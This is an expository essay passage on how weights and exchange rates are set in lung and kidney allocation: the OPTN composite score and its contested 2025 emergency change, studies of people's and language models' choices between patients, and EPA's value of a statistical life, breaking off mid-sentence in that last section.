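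A patient who can expect to live 180 days without a transplant gets about 4 points for urgency, and one who can expect 30 days gets 19. The formula for survival after the transplant is linear, so each expected day adds the same number of points. The two weights are equal, but the exchange rate between days on the waiting list and days after the transplant depends on how urgent the patient's case is. For someone likely to survive the whole year without a transplant, losing a day of waiting-list survival adds as many points as gaining two thirds of a day of post-transplant survival. For someone likely to die within days, losing a day adds as many points as gaining 17 days after the transplant.

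### Reading weights off past decisions

The OPTN looked for weights in two ways. First, it hired a research firm, RTI International, to estimate from records of past allocations the weights a points system would need to imitate the old rules. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reported the results to the OPTN's lung committee, which consists mainly of transplant specialists. The estimated weights were 81 per cent for distance, 7 per cent for urgency and 3 per cent for post-transplant survival.

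Distance got a weight of 81 per cent because the analysis used such a wide range of distances. RTI compared a candidate at the donor's own hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which Alcorn noted might be too far for lungs to travel in practice. As with the journey times to the clinic, a longer range means a larger weight if each mile counts the same. If the 81 points are spread evenly over the 4,415 miles, each thousand miles is worth about 18 points. With a maximum of 1,000 miles, distance would have had 18 points against 19 for everything else, a weight of 49 per cent. With a maximum of 500 miles, its weight would have been about 33 per cent. Alcorn confirmed that with less extreme distances the weight was far below 81 per cent, though still larger than any other.

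### Eight minutes of comparisons

The OPTN also asked people what the weights should be. In the summer of 2020 it put an exercise online that used the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants see two attributes at a time and say which should count for more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats each answer as a ratio, so an answer of 3 counts as "three times as important".

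Suppose a participant rates urgency 3 times as important as biology, biology 2 times as important as efficiency, and urgency 6 times as important as efficiency. These answers are consistent, because 3 × 2 = 6, and they give weights in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or 67, 22 and 11 per cent. If the participant gives 4 for the last comparison, the answers are inconsistent, and the analyst has to find the weights that fit them best. With three attributes, the analyst multiplies each attribute's three ratios (including 1 for the attribute against itself), takes the cube root, and rescales the results to add up to 100. Urgency gets the cube root of 1 × 3 × 4, which is 2.29. Biology gets 0.87 and efficiency 0.5, so the weights are about 62, 24 and 14 per cent. The extra comparisons help an analyst detect careless or confused answers, but a participant who answers consistently may still have misjudged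 what is at stake.

Participants compared six attributes in fifteen pairs, and also compared two aspects of placement efficiency. The 196 respondents included transplant hospital staff (44 per cent) and patients (31 per cent). Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per comparison.

| Attribute | Old policy, estimated (%) | Respondents, 2020 (%) | Score from 2023 (%) |
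|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | 3 | 19 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Being under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 |
| Prior living donor | none | 11 | 5 |
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 10 |

In the respondents' figures, six groups, including patients and hospital professionals, count equally. That was also a choice, and it mattered because the groups disagreed. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that members should read the comments as well as the numbers.

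Participants in the exercise also had to judge importance without being given any numbers, so one might have thought of "placement efficiency" as the difference between 50 and 100 miles, and another as the distance from Boston to San Diego.

### What a day is worth in nautical miles

On 21 October 2020, staff showed the committee what the answers would mean for actual candidates. OPTN (2020) recorded the exchange rates, which give the number of nautical miles closer to the donor that would count for as much as each change:

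| Change in the candidate | Old policy | Committee's answers | Respondents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of waiting-list survival | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more of post-transplant survival | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

Under the old policy, a candidate with 100 expected days of survival would get an offer before an otherwise identical candidate with 99 if the first candidate's hospital was more than 1.2 miles closer to the donor. The committee's answers would have raised that distance to 47 miles. Unlike the 81 per cent, these figures don't grow when the analyst adds more distant hospitals to the comparison. They support the same conclusion, that a small difference in distance could outweigh a difference in survival under the old policy.

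Dividing the first row by the second gives the weight each group put on waiting-list survival relative to post-transplant survival. The committee treated a day on the waiting list as worth 2.8 days after a transplant, and the respondents treated it as worth 0.9. Part of this gap came from the question, which defined post-transplant survival as survival for one year. The committee's chair said almost every recipient lives that long, and members said they would have answered differently about longer survival. The final score uses five-year post-transplant survival and gives it the same weight as waiting-list survival.

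One member found the distance rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. This is good evidence that their first answers did not express what they valued. It does not show that 47 miles is wrong, since another member could accept the same figure. But a judgement about a day and 47 miles deserves more trust than one about "urgency" and "efficiency" in the abstract, because it concerns an actual effect of the score. The member suggested something closer to a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose between detailed cases. Staff had considered one in 2020 but decided it would work less well with patients. Even the simpler exercise had distressed some patients, who felt they were playing God.

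Exchange rates also showed how strong the priority for children would be, but members had to settle by argument whether it was justified. On both sets of answers, a child anywhere in the country would come ahead of an adult in the donor's own hospital, other things being equal. Some members doubted that this was right. Young recipients do not necessarily live longer than older ones, and staff of the national transplant registry put five-year survival for patients under 18 at about 50 per cent. Others appealed to what philosophers call the *fair innings* argument, that a 50-year-old has already had 50 years of life and a 14-year-old has not. In an informal poll, 13 of 15 members put children ahead of medical urgency.

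### Fewer deaths, longer journeys

The new system appeared early on to have reduced deaths on the waiting list and improved access for the most urgent candidates, according to a comment by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2024). But lungs were travelling further, more hospitals were receiving offers, and it took more offers to place each organ.

Patients with blood type O continued to have trouble getting transplants. They can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while those donors' lungs can go to patients of any type. In September 2023 the OPTN changed the rating scale for blood type but kept its weight the same. Two years later the committee was still working on the problem, according to its minutes for 14 October (OPTN, 2025).

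By then the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the OPTN, had found a rise in *allocation out of sequence*, when an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list. The rise coincided with the new score. According to HRSA, about 15 per cent of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. The OPTN's board decided that the committee should address this problem before making further changes for type O patients, because those changes might not work if patients were still being skipped.

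The suspected cause was logistical. A score that draws candidates from a wide area tends to put patients from many hospitals near the top of the list, and a coordinator may give up on contacting each hospital in turn as the donated lungs deteriorate. If nearby patients ranked higher, fewer hospitals would be involved and the coordinator would have less reason to skip anyone. One committee member doubted this because hospitals have an hour to answer the initial offer and then half an hour for each patient, so working through twenty patients could take eleven hours wherever their hospitals are.

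### The emergency vote

In the autumn of 2025 the committee looked at simulations that gave more weight to placement efficiency and reduced the other weights proportionally. According to the minutes of 13 November (OPTN 2025), a higher weight cut the average distance that lungs travelled by about 100 nautical miles, but it could also increase deaths on the waiting list. The chair repeated that the committee would not endorse any policy that increased those deaths. One attendee said a much higher weight would add only two deaths per 100 patient-years on the list.

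A member then asked whether anyone could simulate the effect on compliance, which the change was meant to improve. An attendee answered that this was impossible because compliance depended on unpredictable human behaviour. So the simulations estimated some of the change's drawbacks and a reduction in distance, but not whether that reduction would stop coordinators from skipping patients.

Four days later the committee considered three new curves for converting distance into points (OPTN, 2025). The second curve, with a weight of 15 per cent, reduced the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Transplant rates for type O patients hardly changed, and those for children fell less than under the other two curves. The shortest candidates, who already had the lowest transplant rates, might do slightly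 worse.

HRSA's representatives gave several reasons for acting:

- About 90 per cent of patients on waiting lists had been affected by out-of-sequence allocation, which involved one in five organs of all kinds in the previous year.
- Compliance had fallen most where the new score had changed allocation most, in the Northeast and Midwest.
- The OPTN now faced legal liability, and legal costs were diverting money from patients.
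- The benefits of the 2023 score were uncertain, because nobody could attribute the fall in deaths to the score alone.

The last point is fair, because other things also changed after March 2023. But the same caution applies to HRSA's argument, which relied on a rise in skipped patients after that date. The regional pattern makes the link somewhat more credible. However, the registry's representative associated skipping with wider geographic sharing of any organ, and warned that a higher weight on efficiency might increase skipping. If short or type O patients lost access, their hospitals would need to compensate somehow.

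Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored out-of-sequence allocation, which had been falling for two months. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose the second curve with a weight of 15 per cent, none voted against, and three abstained. According to OPTN (2025), the board heard on 20 November that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time. The board adopted the 15 per cent option as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2.

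### A small change in the weights, a large one in the curve

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. The OPTN raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and multiplied every other weight by 85/90. Waiting-list survival, post-transplant survival and patient access each fell from 25 to 23.61, and biology fell from 15 to 14.17. The exchange rates among these four attributes stayed the same, but each now counts for less relative to placement efficiency, which depends on distance.

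This can reverse the order of two patients whose own condition has not changed. Suppose A and B have the same ratings for survival and patient access. A is easy to match and close to the donor, with ratings of 0.1 for biology and 0.9 for efficiency. B is harder to match and further away, with 0.5 and 0.45. With the old efficiency ratings held fixed, the two attributes contribute:

| | A | B | Leader |
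|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5 | 0.5 × 15 + 0.45 × 10 = 12.0 | B by 1.5 |
| New weights | 0.1 × 14.17 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.9 | 0.5 × 14.17 + 0.45 × 15 = 13.8 | A by 1.1 |

The order changes when the weight on efficiency reaches about 12.9. If the board had taken all five points from biology, A would lead by 2.75. One attendee had suggested taking them from post-transplant survival, reasoning that this would probably not affect deaths before transplant. A would then lead by only 0.75.

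But the ratings also changed, and the new curve changed the score more than the new weight did. Under the old curves and weight, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Under the new curve and weight, the difference is 9 points. The new weight alone would have raised it to only 1.9 points, and the new curve alone to 6.

For a patient expected to survive 100 days without a transplant, one day less of expected survival used to count for about as much as being 45 miles closer to the donor, at distances between 400 and 1,000 miles. That was almost the rate implied by the committee's answers in 2020. Under the new rules, one day counts for about as much as 6 miles in that range. Beyond 1,000 miles, it counts for about as much as 100 miles, because the new curve is much flatter there.

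The vice chair had warned before the vote that a steeper curve could move the system back towards the old circles. The formulas support this warning between 400 and 1,000 miles. However, an exchange rate shows how the score treats a given pair of patients, not how many pairs would switch order, and the simulations predicted fairly modest changes overall.

### What the objectors said

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), backed by 17 other patient groups, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN. It asked why the board had overridden its experts, when the public could comment, and why the board was acting on a problem that had largely resolved itself. ISHLT (2026) made a fuller case against the change in June. It argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had already returned to its level before the 2023 score, and that such allocation had also risen for livers and kidneys after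 other policies that shared organs more widely, so the composite score was not clearly the cause. ISHLT also complained that the OPTN had not completed modelling that the committee had requested.

These are strong objections to the claim that there was an emergency. HRSA's best answer is that the improvement might not last. Coordinators may have skipped fewer patients because officials were watching them, a possibility board members raised. But that is at least as good a reason to keep monitoring as it is to change the score.

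Some of the campaign's descriptions of the vote were misleading. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), an appeal for public comments, said the board took points from "categories such as height, level of antibodies and blood type". A reader could easily conclude that all five points had come from biology, but the board's resolution spread the loss across all the other attributes, and biology supplied only 0.83 of the five points. The campaign also stressed, accurately, that the committee had unanimously opposed the change, but the board adopted the version that the committee had called the most responsible if action was necessary.

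The concern about biology applies wherever the points came from. A highly sensitized patient, whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors, cannot wait for a suitable one to turn up nearby, so points for distance are worth less to that patient than to others. Donna Appell made this argument for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome in the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The syndrome causes severe bleeding and, in several forms, lung scarring. Patients often need platelet transfusions, which can produce antibodies that make a match harder to find. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, pointed out in another comment that none of the published modelling covered highly sensitized patients.

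The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July 2026 (OPTN 2026). The board's agenda for 20 August included a discussion of out-of-sequence offers but no vote on the lung score (OPTN 2026). The emergency amendment expires in May 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

### Was this a fair way to decide?

HRSA and the committee's chair disagreed about values as well as evidence. The chair would not accept any increase in deaths on the waiting list, while HRSA was willing to risk a small one for the sake of an orderly system. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an account of fair priority setting for this kind of disagreement in the 1990s. They thought that people who share the same general principles of justice will still disagree about how to weigh them, and that a decision can nonetheless be legitimate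 if the process meets four conditions. They called the account *accountability for reasonableness*:

- **Publicity.** The decision-makers make their decisions and the reasons for them public.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs under limited resources.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
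- **Enforcement.** Some form of regulation ensures that the process meets the other conditions.

The lung score is much more open to public view than most ways of rationing care. The OPTN publishes its formulas and minutes, and it streamed the November board meeting live. The weakest point is the board's explanation of why it departed from the committee's main recommendation. Darren Lahrman, who had attended that meeting as a board member, asked the board to explain the departure on behalf of LifeLink of Florida, the organ procurement organization he directs.

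HRSA's reasons were relevant. A patient whom a coordinator skips has a legitimate complaint, and even legal costs matter if they use up money meant for patients. But relevance also requires some reason to believe that the chosen means will work. The board had evidence that the new weights would reduce travel, but little evidence that they would reduce skipping, and none from the simulations.

The expiry date and the comment period allow for revision, and the OPTN plans monthly monitoring. However, the public could comment only after the change took effect. The registry's representative told the committee that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for small changes to show up quickly, and that the figures might miss patients who reach transplant in much worse condition. In June a board member asked for public data on out-of-sequence allocation by organ, to help evaluate the emergency change,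 and was told that this was still in development (OPTN, 2026). HRSA is the natural body to hold the OPTN to a fair process, but it had also pressed for this change.

One criticism of Daniels and Sabin's conditions is that they don't require the people affected to take part. Decision-makers can meet the publicity condition by explaining themselves to patients who had no say, and the right to appeal favours those with the time and knowledge to use it. Jennifer Gibson and colleagues, who studied priority setting in Canadian hospitals, therefore proposed a fifth condition, *empowerment*, which requires decision-makers to reduce differences in power among the participants. In the lung case, a patient representative on the committee warned of the risks before the vote, but most patients learned of the change afterwards.

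Another complaint is about the phrase "fair-minded people". If it means people who accept the decision-makers' idea of a relevant reason, the condition is circular. If it means everyone willing to justify their views to others, it excludes very few people. Both the chair and HRSA would pass this looser test, and it doesn't help in choosing between a weight of 10 and a weight of 15. Daniels and Sabin could reply that they never meant the conditions to pick the weight, only to make it acceptable for someone to pick one.

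That reply is reasonable as long as every option is tolerable, but a fair process can also produce an unjust rule. Short candidates, many of them women, already get fewer transplants, and the registry's representative warned that the disadvantages of short stature and blood type O multiply each other. A board could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still choose weights that made this worse. A process therefore needs some limits on its results, and American law sets a few. ISHLT cites the federal rule that where a patient lives or is listed should affect access as little as possible, and HRSA cites the duty to run a system whose members comply with its policies. The two requirements conflict here, and neither ISHLT nor HRSA has proposed how much of one to give up for the other.

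## Asking people and language models who should get a kidney

One member of the lung committee had wanted people to choose between detailed cases instead of comparing attributes in the abstract. Researchers have been running exercises like this with kidneys for several years. They describe two invented patients, ask who should get the only available kidney, and work out from many answers how much each attribute counts. Most of these researchers want to know whether an AI system could learn to make the decisions that the people they consulted would make. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put weights from such choices into a simulated kidney exchange, a scheme that finds matches for patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. They called this a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights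 in a real exchange.

### From choices to weights

The usual model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each patient gets a score, which in these studies is a weighted sum like the one for the clinic sites. The gap between the two scores determines how likely the person is to choose patient A:

**Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))**

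Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life that the transplant would add and 0.4 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has two. A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55 per cent. If A would instead gain 30 years, the gap grows to 1.2 and the probability to 77 per cent.

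In practice, the analyst starts with a person's answers and searches for the weights that make those answers most probable. The weights in the example imply that one child makes up for four years of life. Doubling both weights doesn't change that trade-off, but it raises the 55 per cent to 60. The ratio of the weights therefore describes what the person values, and larger weights in the same ratio mean that the person chooses more consistently.

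Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers to get a single set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objected that pooling makes sense only if people largely agree, and that the survey answers varied greatly. Later kidney studies fitted separate models to individuals. This deals with disagreement between people but still assumes that each person has one stable set of weights and can always choose.

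### The same patients on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's moral preferences are stable. They showed people 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the attributes in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed the answers of 52 people. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people hardly ever departed from their usual choice. On the three pairs that divided opinion, people departed from it 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave consistent answers on all six pairs.

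People do not seem to change their answers because they are rushing. On the contested pairs, they spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took about 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, since somebody with a 55 per cent chance of choosing A will often choose B next time. Reversals on pairs with close scores therefore do not refute the model, though a change in the weights would be a more serious problem for it.

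To look for such changes, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one fitting method, the predictions matched on about 80 per cent of pairs when the models came from two sessions of the same person, and on 73 per cent when they came from two different people. When the researchers replaced people's answers with those of a perfectly consistent rule, the predictions still matched on only 89 per cent of pairs, because one session provides too few answers to determine a model precisely. Roughly half of the disagreement between models of the same person may therefore be an artefact of fitting.

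*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average reversal rates ran from 6 to 20 per cent and were higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs. People whose answers were fairly stable tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, their early answers deserve more trust, but if they were gradually working out what mattered to them, their later answers do. Records of choices cannot distinguish these explanations, so a designer who wants to match people's preferences has to decide on other grounds which session counts.

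### Twenty people explain themselves

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their choices. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum with constant weights cannot express. For example, some participants counted waiting time only once it reached the range of five to ten years, which the interviewers had mentioned as the average survival on dialysis. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

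An analyst can account for thresholds by letting the value of an extra year or child vary, as the civil servants' handbook does for calls per hour. People's reasons are harder to account for. Some participants held heavy drinking against a patient because they took it as a sign that the patient would not look after the new kidney, others because they thought the patient was partly responsible for the disease. Both groups could have the same fitted weight on drinking but might well disagree about a patient who had since stopped.

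Four of the 20 participants changed a stated opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could help allocate kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight.

### Allowing a coin toss

Most of these exercises force people to pick a patient. In an earlier study, *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave the same 15 pairs of patients to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin", which they did 30 per cent of the time.

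If people choose the coin only when they see nothing between the patients, an analyst should be able to drop the coin answers, or count each as half a vote for each patient, and get the same result as from the forced group. Neither method works:

| Votes counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced group | 83% |
| Coin group, without the coin answers | 89% |
| Coin group, with coin answers split equally | 77% |

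If the groups were otherwise alike, the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time had they been forced to choose. They leaned towards one patient, but less strongly than everyone else.

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most flip a coin if they are allowed to. An analyst who saw only the forced choices would conclude that people consider having one fewer drink a week a reason to give somebody a kidney, when most apparently do not think it is enough even to break a tie.

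In a larger experiment, the researchers tested five explanations for choosing the coin, including that the patients are too similar, that both are strong candidates, and that each is better in some respect. No single explanation fitted everyone. The wording of the option also makes the choice harder to interpret, because "flip a coin" does not mean quite the same as "I cannot decide". A person may choose the coin without hesitation, believing that equal chances are fair.

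### Priorities that concern the whole rule

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, July 2026), a theoretical paper, identifies a different gap in the method, which a coin option does not fill. It models a person who has several *priorities*, each with some authority over the person's judgement. Each priority ranks decision rules, which specify who gets what in every possible case. Examples of priorities are "gain as many years of life as possible" and "give each group its proportionate share".

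To apply each priority to a single pair of patients, A and B, the person in the model compares two rules that are identical except that one gives the kidney to A and the other gives it to B. Who gets the other kidneys doesn't affect which rule does better on years of life, but it does affect which does better on proportionality. The complaint that short patients and those with blood type O get too few lungs also depends on the overall allocation, so no single pair of patients could reveal it.

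Flanigan and Si's main example involves two goods and two recipients. Suppose a charity has two food parcels to give, one after the other, to the Adams family or the Baker family. A volunteer puts 90 per cent of her weight on equality and 10 per cent on helping her relatives, the Adamses. Equality favours giving the first parcel to whichever family won't get the second. Since she doesn't know which family that will be, equality gives her no reason to prefer either, and she chooses the Adamses out of loyalty. The same happens with the second parcel. A model fitted to her answers would therefore give both parcels to the Adamses. By her own weights, this result scores 0.10, while one parcel for each family scores 0.95.

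Flanigan and Si proved that this problem has no statistical solution. If a priority cancels out completely in every case, removing it from the model changes only how noisy the person's answers look, so no number of such questions and no fitting method can reveal its weight. Partial cancellation can be just as misleading. In another of their examples, a person wants one recipient to get slightly more than half of the goods. Every answer then leans towards that recipient, and the fitted rule gives that recipient everything. They also proved that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which no priority depends on the rest of the rule and nobody is ever undecided.

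The proofs assume that people treat every way of filling in the rest of the rule alike, but real respondents may not. Somebody who believes that hospitals already favour the young might choose older patients to correct the balance. Their answers would then reflect the concern for balance, but an analyst who did not know about that belief would probably mistake it for a preference for the old. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not yet tried this with real people. For priorities that cancel completely, the method would also require questions about whole rules.

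### Torn or indifferent

The same model separates two states of mind that Bradley-Terry treats alike. It keeps separate totals of the weighted support for each patient, instead of only the difference between them. Suppose a person faces these two choices:

| | Support for A | Support for B | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons on both sides | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hardly any reasons | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

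The differences are equal, so Bradley-Terry gives both choices the same probabilities. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is *indifferent* if the sum is below some threshold. If the sum is high enough but the difference, as a fraction of the sum, is below a second threshold, the person is in *conflict*. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person in the table is in conflict over the choice with strong reasons and indifferent about the other. Flanigan and Si's example of conflict is a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers.

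They looked for such states in the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18. This is suggestive, but the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are also common in people who have a clear view.

Their results about learning come from simulations with no human participants. They generated 40 sets of weights on five attributes and had a program try to recover each set from simulated answers. In one test, the simulated respondents had to choose even when they were undecided, so they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or favoured whoever resembled them. The recovered weights were wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Compared with the best available decisions, decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6 per cent of what was at stake on average, but between 17 and 39 per cent in the worst cases. The average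 may be all that matters for film recommendations, but when a kidney is allocated, the worst-case loss falls on a particular patient.

In another test, respondents could report that they were undecided. After 100 questions in one mid-range setting, the error was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 when respondents were forced to choose and 0.34 when the program discarded reports of indecision. These reports help because they indicate that the support for the two patients is nearly equal or very weak, which often narrows down the weights more than a plain choice does. Asking respondents which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

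These gains may shrink with real people, who could use the option to avoid thinking. In the simulations, forced answers also worked better when respondents were undecided most of the time. Telling conflict from indifference did not speed up learning, but it can affect what to do next. An indifferent person loses nothing by tossing a coin, while someone in conflict has strong reasons on both sides and may want more information or more time.

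### Giving the same patients to language models

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, first released in 2025, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of patients from these experiments to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models, so the details may no longer hold.

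When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose as people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people's choices less well on dependents. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

People and models differed more on trade-offs. The 289 people who compared patients generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they could still favor an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many of the models put drinking ahead of age. Some always decided by a single attribute, which was youth for both DeepSeek models and lighter drinking for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. Such a model has no exchange rate between the attributes, at least over the range tested. On several of Boerstler and colleagues' contested pairs, most models chose the patient whom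 most people had rejected. Compared with people, the models gave relatively more weight to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People went against the majority in 17 per cent of their answers, and the models in 0.2 to 6 per cent. Dickerson and colleagues count this as a failure to represent moral disagreement. But the 17 per cent largely reflects differences between people, while each model answered the same questions repeatedly, and one person who does that is fairly consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues respond that a hospital would in practice query a single system repeatedly, so the spread of that system's answers is what matters. This is a good reason for such a system to tell doctors that people disagree, but not for its verdict to vary at random between identical patients.

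The findings on indecision are harder to explain away, because individuals choose to flip a coin when they can, and the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", had some effect on a few models, but indecision remained rare.

Dickerson and colleagues then *fine-tuned* four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 answers from 132 people. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58 per cent of people's forced choices to 77 per cent, and from 45 to 66 per cent when the coin was available. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers did about as well, with 78 and 64 per cent. The fine-tuned models did start choosing the coin, but over 60 per cent of their coin answers were for pairs where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over three quarters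 of the coin answers that people gave.

### Can combined preferences replace moral argument?

Even with a perfect record of everyone's preferences, someone would still have to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking the public only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, and that AI developers may hide those decisions inside trained models or vague procedures. They disagree with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote most of the kidney studies. In 2024 he and others argued that social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, should guide how developers deal with conflicting human feedback.

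The kidney studies provide some support for Baum and Slavkovik. The researchers decided, before anybody answered a question, to show patients' drinking and past crimes but not their race or religion. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that race and religion should not count, but they disagreed about crime. Some would hold a serious violent offence against a patient. Others thought it medically irrelevant, or feared that counting it would bring the justice system's biases into medicine.

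Suppose that half of the public would subtract 0.4 points for each past crime, and the other half would subtract nothing because they believe hospitals should not punish people. A rule that averages their answers would subtract 0.2 points per crime, although the second group objects to any penalty, however small. A procedure that let a large minority veto a criterion would respect that objection, but the first group's preference would then have no effect. To choose between an average and a veto, the designer must make a moral judgement about how much such an objection should count.

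Defenders of social choice methods can accept all of this. Social choice theorists compare procedures by stating conditions and working out which ones conflict, as Arrow did, so their methods are well suited to making these decisions explicit. Defenders can add that people disagree about moral theories too, and that a designer who builds in one theory imposes it on everyone who rejects it. Researchers in this tradition have also not treated survey answers as final. Freedman and colleagues wanted representatives of patients, donors and hospital staff to take part before anyone used such weights, and Conitzer helped run the experiments that showed how unstable the answers are.

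This is a good answer to the charge of concealment, because a published averaging rule is as open to criticism as the published lung weights. It does not show that combining preferences can replace moral argument, but the case for social choice methods does not require that. Baum and Slavkovik agree that combining preferences is sometimes helpful, though the two sides can still disagree about how much authority the result has. If 60 per cent of the public wanted to penalise past crimes, a public health service would have to take that seriously, because it owes the public a justification for its rules. But even a majority of 90 per cent would give those who think the penalty unjust no reason to change their minds.

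## Air pollution rules and the money value of a life

Federal agencies in the United States also use people's choices to set an exchange rate, in this case between money and the risk of death. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers making power plants clean their exhaust, it has to decide whether preventing deaths and illnesses is worth the cost. A 1993 executive order directs agencies to assess all the costs and benefits of major rules, with useful numerical estimates where possible. For decades, EPA did so by giving each prevented death a money value. In January 2026, it stopped doing this for fine particles and ozone. Reductions in these two pollutants had accounted for most of the benefits it claimed for many air rules.

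### A hundred dollars each

EPA's FAQ page *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the method with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all got this reduction, one fewer of them would die that year, on average. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. Economists call this total the *value of a statistical life*, and the $100 is each person's *willingness to pay*.

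Economists estimate willingness to pay mainly from wages and surveys. If a job with an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 pays $1,000 more than a similar but safer job, the workers who take it are trading risk for money at a rate of $10 million per death. EPA's official value is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust for inflation and rising incomes, according to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*. Inflation alone had raised it to about $11.5 million by 2024, when the Department of Transportation's value was $13.7 million. EPA's figure is based on 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) concludes that newer research is good enough to replace it.

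The figure is a rate for small changes, like the price of a life-year implied by the Human Development Index. Somebody who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death probably does not have $10 million to escape certain death, and would not accept $10 million to be killed. The figure also doesn't measure what a particular person's life is worth, to that person or to anyone else. EPA (2016) called the term "value of a statistical life" "often-misunderstood" and planned to replace it. But the method rests on the moral claim that the protection people get should depend on how much they would give up for it.

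### Whose dollars count for more

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A cleaner may offer $30 for the same reduction in risk that a surgeon would buy for $300, even though both want to live equally much. The EPA avoids this for deaths by using one average value for everyone. For other effects, such as higher electricity bills, the standard method counts every dollar equally, whoever gains or loses it.

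In 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major rules, revised its guidance on this point. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) allowed agencies to give more weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer groups. The *distributional weight* for a group is

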